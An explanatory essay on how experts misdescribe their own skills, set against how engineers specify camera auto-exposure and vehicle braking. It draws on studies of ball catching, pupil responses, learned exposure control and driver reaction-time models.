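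The researchers filmed each student's catch closest to eye level and found that the angle of gaze rose all the way. Only one of the nine students said so. Six said that it rose and then stayed constant, an understandable mistake because the rise does slow down. The other two said that it dropped sharply at the last moment. Shyness about a vague memory might explain why a student would say nothing, but it can't easily explain why students would confidently give a wrong answer.

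In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects* (1998), Fourneret and Jeannerod had people draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed them a line from a computer screen. In some trials the computer skewed the line, and people adjusted their strokes to compensate without realising where their hands had really gone.

A follow-up experiment, *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, measured how large a distortion can go unnoticed. People tracking a target could not tell a 20-degree rotation from no rotation, although their movements changed direction and became less accurate. They noticed a 60-degree rotation. Whether people notice a correction therefore depends on its size, and a driver may well know about a violent swerve but miss the small adjustments that keep her in lane.

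The complaint about poor questions is more serious for a well-known study of golfers. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr (2001) asked novices and experts to write down what they remembered of their last putt. The novices listed about two more mechanical steps than the experts, such as positioning the hands, and Beilock and Carr took this to mean that experts no longer control a putt step by step. But Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson point out in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* that the instructions began "Pretend that your friend just walked into the room" and required enough detail for the friend to copy the putt. Because this amounts to requesting a golf lesson, an expert could answer from general knowledge of golf and might leave out whatever she thought a friend would take for granted.

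Arsal and colleagues had 52 golfers say their thoughts aloud while putting from about one and two metres. The better golfers reported more thoughts than the weaker ones, and both groups reported more when a putt was harder. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned the mechanics of the stroke. Arsal and colleagues believe that the thinking that increases with skill is mainly planning and analysis. If driving is similar, an experienced driver should be able to explain why she moved out from behind a lorry, even if she can say little about how her hands moved the wheel.

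Asking experts to watch themselves more closely can make them perform worse. In a 2002 experiment by Beilock and colleagues, experienced golfers putted worse when they had to monitor one part of their stroke. Golfers in a later study who chose what to adjust did not get worse. An engineer who tells a driver to concentrate on her wrists might therefore get an accurate description of driving that is worse than her usual driving.

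### An expert's account as a specification

A programmer may notice when an expert leaves something out, because the program will reach a situation for which it has no instruction. A wrong answer is harder to detect. For example, the students' account of gaze going up and then down is clear and complete enough to program, but a robot that ran so that its gaze followed this pattern would never catch a ball at eye level.

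Confidence and agreement, the usual checks on testimony, don't help much here. In Reed and colleagues' experiments, confidence did not predict accuracy, and in the third one the better players were more confident but no more accurate. Going with the majority wouldn't be safe either, since six of the nine students gave the same wrong description.

Reed and colleagues also describe a neural network that learned to catch without being given a description of how to do it. McLeod and a colleague gave it the changing angle of gaze as input and used its output to control its acceleration forwards or backwards. They started with many random variants, kept those that got closest to the ball, and combined their structures to make the next generation. After about 50 rounds, the network reached the right place at the same time as the ball by keeping its angle of gaze rising at a decreasing rate, as people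 do.

Any of the students could have supplied the objective "get to the ball", and it was good enough. McLeod knew from years of research that the input that mattered was the angle of gaze, but only one of the 18 ball players in the first experiment had mentioned it. The sideways push in a lane change may be a real example of an unnoticed input, like the sound of wet tyres, since a recording of the steering wheel would show the second steering movement but not the push.

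## The pupil and the camera's exposure control

Drivers can't say how they narrow their pupils as they come out of a tunnel, but physiologists can trace the response almost nerve by nerve. They are less sure what it is for. By contrast, everyone knows the objective of catching a ball, but hardly anyone can describe the method. A car's camera also has to adjust to the brighter light outside the tunnel, and its designer has to decide what the exposure control should achieve.

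### From the retina to the iris

Mathôt (2018), in *Pupillometry*, sets out the route that the signal takes:

1. Light falls on the retina, and nerve impulses travel along the optic nerve to the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the two eyes meet.
2. The impulses continue to the pretectal nuclei, a pair of small cell groups in the midbrain.
3. Each pretectal nucleus sends signals to both of the Edinger-Westphal nuclei, so a light shone into one eye narrows both pupils.
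4. The oculomotor nerve carries the signal to a relay just behind the eye, and short nerves take it on to the iris sphincter, a ring of muscle that tightens round the pupil like a cord.

This route bypasses the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which handles conscious vision. A second muscle pulls the iris outwards to widen the pupil, and its nerves start in brain areas that regulate wakefulness and arousal.

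The pupil starts to narrow about 0.2 seconds after a light comes on and reaches its smallest size at about 1.5 seconds. At 100 km/h, a driver leaving a tunnel has gone nearly 6 metres before her pupils start to narrow and about 40 metres before they finish. The rods and cones, the receptors used for ordinary sight, drive this first narrowing, but their signal soon weakens. A slower type of light-sensitive cell then keeps the pupil small for as long as the light lasts. In the dark, the pupil can take many seconds to widen again.

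### A 16-fold range

The human pupil's diameter ranges from roughly 2 to 8 millimetres. The light it admits is proportional to its area, so the widest pupil lets in (8/2)² = 16 times as much as the narrowest. Camera engineers express such ratios in decibels, with 20 decibels for every factor of ten, so the pupil's range is about 24 decibels.

According to *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021), the brightest surfaces people see are about 10¹⁴ times as bright as the dimmest, a span of 280 decibels. To keep the light on the retina constant across that range by itself, a pupil 2 millimetres wide in the brightest conditions would have to open to 20 kilometres in the dimmest, so keeping brightness constant can't be the pupil's whole purpose. Much of the adjustment happens in the retina, where the rods and cones change their sensitivity, although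 the rods need tens of minutes to adapt fully to darkness.

People don't see the world brighten when their pupils widen, either. Wardhani, Boehler and Mathôt (2022), in *The influence of pupil responses on subjective brightness perception*, asked 30 people to compare the brightness of two rings, with a memory test in between. After a wrong answer on the test, people's pupils were larger and let in about 5% more light, yet the second ring looked slightly darker to them. Wardhani and colleagues speculate that the visual system adjusts for pupil size. If so, a driver can't tell how large her pupils are from how bright the road looks.

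### What the pupil is for

Mathôt thinks the pupil is more likely to narrow to balance sharpness against sensitivity than to protect the eye, which many people assume is the reason. He finds little evidence that everyday light would damage the retina even through a wide pupil, and a narrow one offers little protection to someone staring at the sun.

A narrow pupil uses only a small part of the lens, which reduces blur. Someone focusing on the far distance sees sharply from about 2 metres outwards with a 2-millimetre pupil, but only from about 7 metres with an 8-millimetre one. In bright light, a narrow pupil can also improve the ability to make out fine detail by about 20%. Below about 2 millimetres, light spreading at the edge of the opening starts to blur the image. A wide pupil gives a less sharp image but collects more light, which helps the eye see faint objects.

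*Increasing pupil size is associated with improved detection performance in the periphery* (Eberhardt, Strauch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Campbell and Gregory that supports this account. Campbell and Gregory widened people's pupils with a drug, then had them look at grid patterns through artificial openings of different sizes. At each brightness level, the opening that gave the best resolution was about the size of a natural pupil. Eberhardt and colleagues tested the other half of the trade-off by asking 31 people to spot faint rings away from the centre of their gaze. The odds of seeing a ring were about a third higher when the surrounding screen was dark, which makes pupils widen. A second experiment used an eye tracker and directly linked larger pupils to better detection.

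By narrowing in sunshine, the pupil limits how much sensitivity the retina loses. This may also help a driver who then enters a tunnel to see a little better during the first few minutes of darkness.

Mathôt suspects that all these benefits are small in humans, and that people would see nearly as well if their pupils stayed the same size. The pupil may matter more to other animals, such as geckos, whose pupils can change 300-fold in area.

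### More than a reflex

The pupil responds to attention as well as light, so an engineer couldn't copy it with just a light meter and a small motor. *New Light on the Mind's Eye* (Mathôt and Van der Stigchel, 2015) describes an experiment in which people looked at the centre of a screen that was bright on one side and dark on the other. A voice told them which side to attend to without moving their eyes. Their pupils were smaller when they attended to the bright side, although the light reaching their eyes was the same.

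The pupil also starts to adjust before the eyes move towards something bright. People make about three eye movements a second, and the pupil responds with a delay of 0.2 seconds, so without this preparation it would often be responding to whatever they had just stopped looking at. Mental effort and surprise also widen the pupil, so a driver's pupils may widen slightly during a difficult merge even if the light doesn't change.

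In *Both a Gauge and a Filter*, Ebitz and Moore (2019) trace some of this influence to the frontal eye field, a cortical area that directs gaze and attention. In monkeys, a weak current applied there could strengthen or weaken the pupil's response to a flash of light, depending on where the flash appeared. They propose that the brain adjusts the pupil to suit what the animal is trying to see.

But the effects are small. Ebitz and Moore put the effect of attention at about a tenth of a millimetre, too little to matter much to someone with normal eyesight, and they accept that it may be a by-product of evolution. A light meter and a motor would reproduce most of the pupil's response to light. The more useful finding for an engineer is that the best opening depends on what the person needs to see, as it does with a camera.

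### Auto-exposure

A camera's two main controls are exposure time, which is how long the sensor collects light, and gain, which is how much the camera amplifies the signal. Auto-exposure is the control loop that sets them. A common version aims for an average pixel value halfway between black and white:

next exposure = current exposure × (0.5 × maximum pixel value) / (average pixel value)

If the maximum is 4,095 and the average is 512, the camera quadruples its exposure. This rule can be written on one line, like the cruise controller's formula.

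Auto-exposure often works well. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), a robot arm picked up and placed objects under four different learned policies. Cutting the room's light to less than a tenth of its original level changed the average image brightness of the robot's two cameras by only 3% and 19%, most likely because of auto-exposure. The policies' success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the test was too small to rule out a change of about 20 points either way.

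A camera that imitated the pupil would make the wrong trade-off. A longer exposure collects more light but adds motion blur, while a higher gain brightens the image but amplifies noise. Neither setting changes the depth of field, which is one of the main things a pupil controls.

In a high-contrast scene, every exposure setting leaves some part of the image too bright or too dark, so the algorithm has to prioritise some parts over others. *Examining Autoexposure for Challenging Scenes* (2023) asked people which results they preferred, and most chose those from a method that exposed for the parts of the scene likely to attract attention. A simple average of brightness favours whatever fills most of the frame, even a blank wall.

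### Leaving a tunnel

Near the end of a tunnel, dark walls fill most of the image and the exit is a small bright patch. A camera that sets exposure from the image's average brightness will use a long exposure, so the patch and any cars in it turn white. There may be no single exposure that shows everything, since Onzon and colleagues put the brightness range of a typical outdoor scene at 120 decibels and that of an ordinary sensor at 60 to 70.

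The exposure is then far too long when the car comes out. *Bracketing Shows the Way* (Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exit where the light rises from 30 to 80,000 lux, a factor of about 2,700. If the whole view brightened this much between two frames, every pixel would reach its maximum. The averaging rule would only halve the exposure each frame, because a white pixel doesn't show how much too bright it is. Detail would start to return after about 11 halvings. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 32 metres per second (115 km/h) would cover nearly 12 metres in that time. In a real tunnel, the exit grows larger in the image as the car approaches, so the camera can start adjusting earlier, but designers often slow the adjustment to prevent flicker.

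Tomasi, Wagstaff and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection*, trained a neural network to adjust the camera before the light changes, to help a program that estimates a vehicle's movement by following small details, such as corners and edges, from one image to the next. Two cameras side by side on a car took pictures at different settings. For each moment, the researchers looked at the next four frames and trained the network to choose the settings that gave the most detail and the most matches.

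The network learned to reduce gain and exposure before the car left a tunnel, a little like a pupil narrowing before the eyes reach a bright object. It also learned to let the sky turn white, since the sky offers little help with navigation. In eight test drives through tunnels in Ontario, the tracking program never lost track of the car's position when the network controlled the camera. With the camera's built-in control, it failed on all eight drives, each time because of overexposed images at a tunnel exit.

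### Training exposure on the detector's errors

Onzon and colleagues instead trained the exposure control to help a neural network find cars, people, bicycles and other objects in the image. They trained the two together.

After each frame, the controller chooses the exposure for the next one. One branch of its network receives 59 histograms, which count the pixels at each brightness in the whole image and in smaller sections. The other branch receives features that the object detector has already computed, which contain some information about what is in the scene. The network combines the two branches and multiplies the current exposure by a number between 0.1 and 10.

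Ordinary recordings cannot be used to train such a controller, because exposure control is a closed loop in which each setting changes the next image. A recording shows the scene only at the exposure the camera used, and detail lost in a white patch cannot be recovered. Onzon and colleagues therefore collected 1,600 pairs of consecutive images with a camera that combines several exposures to cover a dynamic range of 140 decibels. They could then calculate what an ordinary camera would have recorded at other settings, including the noise.

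Each training step simulated the first image at an exposure up to ten times too high or too low. The controller computed a correction, and the detector searched the second image at the corrected exposure. Training then used the detector's errors to adjust both networks, so nobody had to specify what a well-exposed image looks like.

The researchers measured the result as mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. Their best-known figure, a gain of 6.6 points, comes from simulated tests in which the first exposure was wrong by a factor of ten. The trained controller scored 33.35 in those tests, against 26.77 for averaging. When the error was only a factor of 1.5, the gain was about 3 points. In real traffic, with two cameras side by side on a windscreen and several tunnels on the route, the trained controller scored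 32.37, against 28.80 for averaging.

Two other results suggest that the controller did not need much understanding of the scene. With the histograms alone, it achieved most of the full gain in the hardest simulated test, scoring 32.17. In the same test, retraining the detector on the new driving images had already raised the score from 15.35 to 26.77 while exposure was still set by plain averaging, a larger improvement than changing the exposure control produced.

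### JOCA and the case for simple averaging

This simulation left out the extra motion blur that a longer exposure causes, so training did not penalize it. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, found that a controller trained this way lengthens the exposure in noisy conditions to get a cleaner signal, which blurs the moving image.

JOCA optimizes the camera hardware, exposure control and object detector together. During training, it tries small changes to the exposure time and gain, runs the detector on the resulting images, and updates the controller to move towards the settings that worked best. The controller can therefore learn to account for blur without an equation linking blur to the detector's errors. A similar search selects the camera's sensor.

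Yan and colleagues tested the method on images from Waymo's cars, adding noise and blur by computer. The scores below are again mean average precision out of 100, but the test of whether the detector has located an object is stricter, so they are not comparable with the earlier scores.

| Condition | Trained exposure control, standard camera | Averaging, optimised camera | JOCA |
|---|---|---|---|
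| Normal noise and blur | 31.6 | 29.7 | 33.1 |
| 10 times the noise | 30.3 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| 20 times the noise | 27.2 | 28.9 | 31.9 |
| Twice the blur | 30.4 | 29.3 | 31.6 |
| 4 times the blur | 26.9 | 27.2 | 31.7 |

JOCA scored highest in all five conditions, but averaging beat the earlier trained controller in three of them. Averaging used a camera chosen for the task, often with larger pixels that collect more light, and a better sensor can evidently make up for a cruder rule.

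Other comparisons favour averaging even more. *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (Gamache, Fortin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on recordings from 59 routes, including snowy forest with deep shade, and found that classical auto-exposure was still the best for working out a robot's position. This need not conflict with the failures in Ontario's tunnels, because averaging copes well with gradual changes in light, and a test made up mostly of such changes will favour it.

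Which exposure method scores higher can also depend on how they are tested. Lens is a system that chooses the exposure at which an image classifier is most confident. On an existing set of rephotographed prints, it scored 49%, against 28% for ordinary auto-exposure. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, using four new arrangements of print and camera, and auto-exposure scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher in all of them. It also scored higher in a small trial with four model objects, 62.5% to 51.4%. Auto-exposure may have done worse in the original test because the camera set its exposure for a large white page, which left the small picture on it too dark.

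Yuan and colleagues also worked out how well a controller could do if it always picked the best available exposure. On the new prints, this ideal controller scored between 79% and 96%, far ahead of both systems when the prints were small. These scores are somewhat generous, because the controller had 27 exposures to choose from and its choices were based on which ones led to the right answer. Further improvement is probably still possible, although Lens did not achieve it.

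Nearly all of this disagreement is about what the control loop should aim for, which depends on how the image will be used, rather than how to write the loop. A photographer wants a pleasing picture, while a navigation program needs details it can track. *ADEPT* (2026) sets exposure and gain to help a program judge distance from a single camera. Even "find the objects" is an incomplete goal, since mean average precision treats missing a parked car the same as missing one about to pull out. Designers face the same weighting problem when they write a reward function for driving.

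### Cameras that do not work like pupils

An eye's single pupil adjusts the light reaching the whole retina at once. Some car cameras avoid this limit by combining several exposures into one image. They can cover a brightness range of up to 140 decibels, but moving objects may leave false edges because the exposures happen at different times.

The camera in Gamache and colleagues' tunnel system cycles through three separate exposures, producing a dark, a medium and a bright image. One control loop sets the dark image so that only about 1% of pixels come close to white, and another sets the bright image so that only about 1% come close to black. When the car leaves the tunnel, at least one of the three images is likely to contain usable detail, so the system doesn't have to predict the change in brightness. In a tunnel test with a remote-controlled car, the system reduced the error in the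 estimated position by 78% compared with ordinary auto-exposure. The researchers took fewer frames per second to imitate a speed of 32 metres per second, and the program that combines the images doesn't yet run in real time.

*Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026) describes a method that varies the exposure even within a single image. The method is designed to measure a person's pulse from video inside a car, where half of the face may be in sunlight and the other in shadow.

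A robot can also change the light itself. Turkar, Kim and Dantu (2025), in *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk*, fitted a four-legged robot with a lamp and sent it through a pipe beneath the Erie Canal. Their program adjusted the lamp and the exposure time together, and the robot could track image details about three times as long as it could with auto-exposure and no lamp. Running the lamp at full power worked less well, partly because the wet walls reflected the light. The program took about 20 seconds to find the best combination, and the robot could stop during the search, which a car leaving a tunnel cannot do.

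## Braking gently and braking in an emergency

The driver who leaves the tunnel and finds a queue at the lights has braked so often that she could hardly explain how she does it. An engineer can calculate an ordinary stop with one short formula, but passengers would dislike the result, and the formula can't be used to tell when a situation is no longer ordinary.

### One stop in numbers

Suppose she is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and wants to stop at a line 45 metres ahead. If she brakes equally hard all the way, she needs:

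deceleration = speed² / (2 × distance) = 15² / (2 × 45) = 2.5 m/s²

Her speed falls by 2.5 metres per second every second, so the stop takes 6 seconds.

| Time | Speed | Distance left | Distance left ÷ speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m/s | 45 m | 3 s |
| 2 s | 10 m/s | 20 m | 2 s |
| 4 s | 5 m/s | 5 m | 1 s |
| 5 s | 2.5 m/s | 1.25 m | 0.5 s |

The formula gives 2.5 m/s² in every row. A controller can therefore keep recalculating it from the current speed and distance, and correct for a slope or a weak brake. *Measuring drivers' visual information needs during braking* (Saffarian, de Winter and Senders, 2015) describes a model of human drivers that works this way. At each moment, the modelled driver adjusts the pedal in proportion to the difference between the deceleration she needs and her current deceleration.

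This stop ends unpleasantly. While the car slows, the passengers lean into their seat belts and tense their muscles to stay upright. When the wheels stop turning, the deceleration drops from 2.5 m/s² to zero in an instant and everyone rocks back. Passengers feel this sudden change as a lurch. The rate at which acceleration changes is called jerk.

Drivers avoid it by easing the pedal just before the car stops. If she lets the deceleration fall steadily to zero over the last second, the car goes slightly further:

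extra distance = deceleration × (easing time)² / 24 = 2.5 × 1² / 24 ≈ 0.10 m

She can recover those 10 centimetres by braking beforehand at 2.506 m/s² instead of 2.5, a difference nobody would feel. The stop takes about half a second longer.

A gradual start adds far more distance, because the car is still moving fast. If the deceleration takes half a second to build up, the car covers an extra 3.7 metres, and the driver has to brake at about 2.7 m/s² to stop at the line.

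Suppose an engineer scores a braking controller only on where the car stops and its peak deceleration. Constant deceleration gets the best score, because every other way of stopping at the line involves braking harder than 2.5 m/s² at some point. The eased stop scores slightly worse, so a learning system that maximised this score would lurch at every red light. Adding a penalty for jerk would fix the problem, and designers of driving rewards often include one, but someone first has to realise that the lurch matters.

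### Tau and tau-dot

The last column of the table is tau, the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. It is the time the car would take to reach the line if it held its current speed. David Lee (1976), in *A Theory of Visual Control of Braking Based on Information about Time-to-Collision*, proposed that drivers could control their braking with this one quantity, without needing to judge distance, speed or deceleration.

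A driver can see tau without measuring distance or speed. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is stopped at the line. From 45 metres away, it takes up an angle of about 0.04 radians in her view, and as she approaches at 15 metres per second, that angle grows by about 0.0133 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives 3 seconds, the same as dividing the distance by the speed. The car's width cancels out, so she doesn't need to know it.

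Lee's account of braking also uses tau-dot, the rate at which tau changes. If s is the distance left, v the speed and a the deceleration, then tau is s/v. The distance shrinks at a rate of v and the speed at a rate of a, so the rule for differentiating a quotient gives:

tau-dot = (−v² + sa) / v² = −1 + sa/v²

With no braking, a is zero and tau-dot is −1, since the line gets one second closer every second. In the worked stop, sa/v² = 45 × 2.5 / 15² = 0.5, so tau-dot is −0.5. It keeps that value all the way to the line, so tau in the table falls by one second every two seconds.

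The driver can judge her braking by whether tau-dot is above or below −0.5. If she brakes at only 2 m/s², tau-dot starts at −0.6, and she will cross the line at 24 km/h unless she brakes harder. If she brakes at 3 m/s², tau-dot starts at −0.4, and she will stop 7.5 metres short of the line.

But a driver who holds tau-dot at exactly −0.5 until the end will lurch, because she is braking at a constant rate. If she eases off the brake in the last second, tau-dot is −1/3 during that second. She could hold that value for the whole stop, and her deceleration would fall steadily to zero. However, she would have to begin braking at 3.3 m/s², and the stop would take 9 seconds, which might annoy the driver behind.

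### How people control a stop

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether drivers use tau-dot. In *Visual Control of Braking*, Yilmaz and Warren (1995) had participants use a brake to control a simulated approach to an object. Tau-dot averaged −0.51 while participants braked. Their brake adjustments gave two estimates of the critical value separating braking harder from easing off, −0.44 and −0.52.

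The average is weaker evidence than it looks, because a driver who judged her distance and speed and then braked at a constant deceleration would also produce −0.5. Yilmaz and Warren ran a better test by removing the chequered ground from the display, so that people saw only the object growing larger. This made no overall difference to their braking, as Lee's theory predicts. In later simulations, however, people braked worse without the ground, so they were probably getting some information about speed and distance from it.

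The tau-dot hypothesis did less well in real cars. In *A Test of the Tau-Dot Hypothesis of Braking Control*, Rock, Harris and Yates (2006) asked drivers of instrumented cars to stop as close as possible to a target, starting at different speeds and different times from it. The results gave little support to tau-dot and fitted better with the idea that drivers estimate the deceleration they need and aim for it directly.

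Brett Fajen has questioned whether drivers aim for any particular deceleration. Saffarian and colleagues summarise his view that drivers pay attention to which actions are still possible. They give the example of a car travelling at 40 m/s, 100 metres behind another travelling at 20 m/s. The driver could avoid a collision by braking immediately at 2 m/s² or 6 m/s², or by waiting until the gap is 50 metres and then braking at 4 m/s². If Fajen is right, a recording of one successful stop shows only one of many choices the driver could have made.

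Saffarian and colleagues also tested whether braking is a stored movement that drivers can carry out without looking. They had 24 people stop at marked positions in a simulator, and in half the trials the screens went blank when braking was due to begin. With the screens blank, drivers stopped too early and at inconsistent positions if the stopping point was at least 6 seconds away. They also tended to use medium brake pressure, whereas they used more light and heavy pressure when they could see. In a separate test, they underestimated distances in the simulator by 70%, which would explain the early stops. Drivers evidently rely on seeing the road during a long stop.

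An engineer can build a braking controller without settling this dispute, because radar measures both distance and closing speed. Settling it matters more for predicting what the human driver behind will do.

### When smooth braking is the wrong goal

Scoring drivers on how smoothly they brake can favour inexperienced drivers over experienced ones. In *Validating a novel set of driving scenarios and measures*, Verschoor (2022) compared 13 experienced drivers with 16 inexperienced ones in a Porsche simulator. The experienced drivers drove faster and braked more abruptly before curves.

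The two groups did not differ significantly on any of Verschoor's measures of how well they controlled the car, so abrupt braking is not necessarily a mark of skill. He suggests that more competent drivers make the task harder for themselves by driving faster.

Some insurers already reward drivers for avoiding hard braking, and Tesla's Safety Score also includes hard braking. Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues (2024), in *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment*, accept that such measures help predict who will crash. But a driver may brake hard because a pedestrian has stepped out, and Driessen and colleagues worry that drivers who expect a penalty will hesitate when they need to brake hard. They did not test whether drivers hesitate for this reason.

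They did try a different way of judging hard braking. One of them drove three scenes in a simulator. In the first, he stopped calmly behind two parked buses, and in the second, he waited until the last moment to brake. In the third, a bus came out from behind a wall and he had to brake hard. A fixed limit on deceleration would probably have flagged both of the last two scenes. The researchers then ran the recordings through Openpilot, an open-source driving system, and compared its target speed with the driver's actual speed. In the second scene, the target speed dropped well before the driver braked. In the third, it dropped at about the same time as he braked, because the bus had been hidden from the camera too.

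Three staged drives are only a demonstration of the method. It also needs a system that already brakes at sensible times, so it can't be used to specify good braking in the first place. Still, it distinguishes two stops that look alike in a record of deceleration.

Even a short delay in braking can make a collision much more likely. In *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, de Winter, Saffarian and Senders (2022) had 12 people follow a simulated car at 96 km/h. In the most urgent trials, the gap was 13.4 metres, or half a second, and the car ahead braked at 6.5 m/s². Drivers collided with it in 16% of these trials when they could see its brake lights, and in 30% when they could not. When the screens also went blank for 0.4 seconds, they collided in 67%. They were already pressing the brake as far as it would go, so they could not make up the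 lost time.

When the car ahead braked gently, the same drivers coped with a 2-second delay by braking harder. Some braked too hard, slowing at 10 m/s² when the car ahead was slowing at 1.7 m/s², despite instructions not to slam the pedal. The participants knew that the car ahead would keep braking, so the collision rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. But the experiment shows that neither "brake gently" nor "brake hard if you are late" works as a rule, because the right pressure depends on how much distance and braking force remain.

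### Why there is no single reaction time

A programmer who wanted to imitate a human emergency stop might start with a reaction time. Marc Green's much-cited 2000 review gave 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for a common signal such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. The programmer could then write one line making the simulated driver wait 1.5 seconds before braking.

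Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, found that real drivers do not behave like this. They studied recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a car, lorry or bus hit or nearly hit the vehicle ahead. For each event, they measured how fast the vehicle ahead was looming, or growing in the driver's view, using 1 divided by tau, which rises as a collision gets closer.

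Most drivers braked soon after this number reached about 0.2 per second, meaning a collision was 5 seconds away at the current closing speed. A driver approaching a stationary car at 15 metres per second reaches this threshold 75 metres away. Drivers who had been looking elsewhere and looked back after the threshold braked about 0.4 seconds after looking back on average, and sooner when the danger was greater. Drivers who had been watching the road throughout were less predictable. About two-thirds braked within a second after the threshold, and the rest braked either before it or more than a second after it.

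Brake lights explain much less about when drivers brake. In 59% of the events that Markkula and colleagues could time, the brake lights of the vehicle ahead were on for the whole period examined, so the driver could not have been responding to the lights coming on. In many of the other events, the driver braked more than a second after the lights came on, and sometimes five or six seconds after.

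Recordings of crashes and near-crashes leave out drivers who braked early enough to avoid trouble, which could make drivers look slower than they are. Markkula and colleagues checked this against four simulator experiments, which included every response. Average reaction times ranged from about 1 to 3 seconds, and the pattern from the real crashes predicted most of the variation. On this account, a long reaction time mainly means that the danger developed slowly after the researcher started timing.

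Drivers also increase brake pressure faster in more urgent situations. Markkula and colleagues found that deceleration built up faster when the vehicle ahead was looming faster at the moment the driver started to brake. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a computer model of a driver that shows a similar pattern, braking harder when the situation is more urgent.

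#### Adding up the evidence

A fixed threshold doesn't explain why alert drivers vary so much in when they brake. Markkula and colleagues prefer a model in which the brain adds up evidence until there is enough to act. Looming and brake lights count in favour of braking, and a turn signal on the car ahead may count against it, because it suggests the car is about to leave the lane. When the evidence is weak, the total grows slowly, and random variation in the brain strongly affects when the driver brakes. Strong looming raises the total to the level needed for braking almost at once.

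In its usual form, the model changes the total D over a short time dt by:

dD = v dt + σ dW

Here v is the strength of the evidence, which can change as the gap closes, and σ dW is random noise. The driver brakes when D reaches a set boundary.

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence-accumulation models to traffic. In several comparisons, these models described response timing better than a fixed delay or threshold did, but they did not consistently beat other kinds of model. In one study of brake timing, an accumulation model did better than a looming threshold but worse than an ordinary statistical regression. Researchers had tested most of the models only on the data used to fit them. Of the 28 publications, 23 share at least one author with the review.

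Looming can't be the whole explanation either, since the back of a car also grows larger during the worked stop and the driver isn't alarmed by it. Engström and colleagues (2024), whose work is among the 28, propose that the evidence that counts is evidence that surprises the driver. Brake lights ahead are no surprise when the traffic light is red, but on an open motorway they are. Using 36 crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was unimpaired and watching the road, they fitted a simple formula:

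response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first surprising sign until the danger is clear. If a car cuts in so suddenly that the two coincide, the formula predicts a response after 0.63 seconds. If the danger takes 3 seconds to become clear, it predicts a response after about 2 seconds. The correlation in the data was only 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for about 30% of the variation in response time between events. The formula fits on one line, but it depends on human judgement about what drivers expect, because people had to watch each video and decide when a reasonable driver would first have been surprised.

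Waymo uses this approach to build a reference driver to compare with its cars. *Benchmarking AV safety* (Waymo, 2022) describes this imaginary driver as always attentive and never tired. In simulations of fatal crashes, Waymo's software avoided more collisions than the reference driver did. Waymo ran this comparison itself, but such a driver is a demanding standard.

### A careful driver in a regulation

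Regulators need a standard that a test laboratory can apply to any manufacturer's car. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets one for systems that keep a car in its lane without help from the driver, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, and now allows speeds up to 130 km/h.

Its rule for a slower car that cuts in resembles the worked stop. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than:

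closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first part is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² is just enough to avoid a crash, and the second allows for a delay before braking. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the limit is 1.6 seconds, or a gap of 24 metres. The car travels 5.25 metres during the delay and needs the remaining 18.75 metres to brake. The rule applies only if the other car has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds before the measurement, so the system has just over a second in all before it must brake.

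The regulation also defines when gentle braking stops being appropriate. After a car cuts in, the system has to restore its following distance "without any harsh braking" unless an emergency manoeuvre is necessary. A collision risk counts as imminent, and so justifies an emergency manoeuvre, if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent the collision. The stop in the worked example needs half that deceleration. For speeds up to 60 km/h, a table sets the minimum following distance for cars, from 1 second of travel at walking pace to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h.

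The regulation contains two models of a driver for judging which crashes a system should have been able to prevent, as European Commission researchers explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. One represents a "careful and competent" human. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), this modelled driver first lifts off the accelerator, which slows the car at 0.4 m/s², and then brakes at up to 7.59 m/s². The deceleration builds up at 12.65 m/s³, so it takes 0.6 seconds to reach its maximum.

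The other model assigns degrees of danger to distances between safe and unsafe. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the model's settings, including a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, a comfortable deceleration of 4 m/s² and a maximum of 6 m/s². With these settings, a driver closing at 15 metres per second needs about 33 metres to lose that speed, including the distance travelled during the reaction time and while braking builds up.

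Neither model is meant to reproduce everything Markkula and colleagues observed. The regulators chose a reaction time of 0.75 seconds to set how good a driver the machine has to match. That figure would be a poor prediction for most drivers, but a fixed number is easier to test against than an account of surprise.

The regulation still states parts of the standard in words rather than numbers. It requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users and does not put a figure on "harsh". The original text, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, required at least the level of a "competent and careful human driver" in situations without a specific rule. Someone then has to make the kind of judgement the numbers were meant to avoid, by deciding what such a driver would have done.

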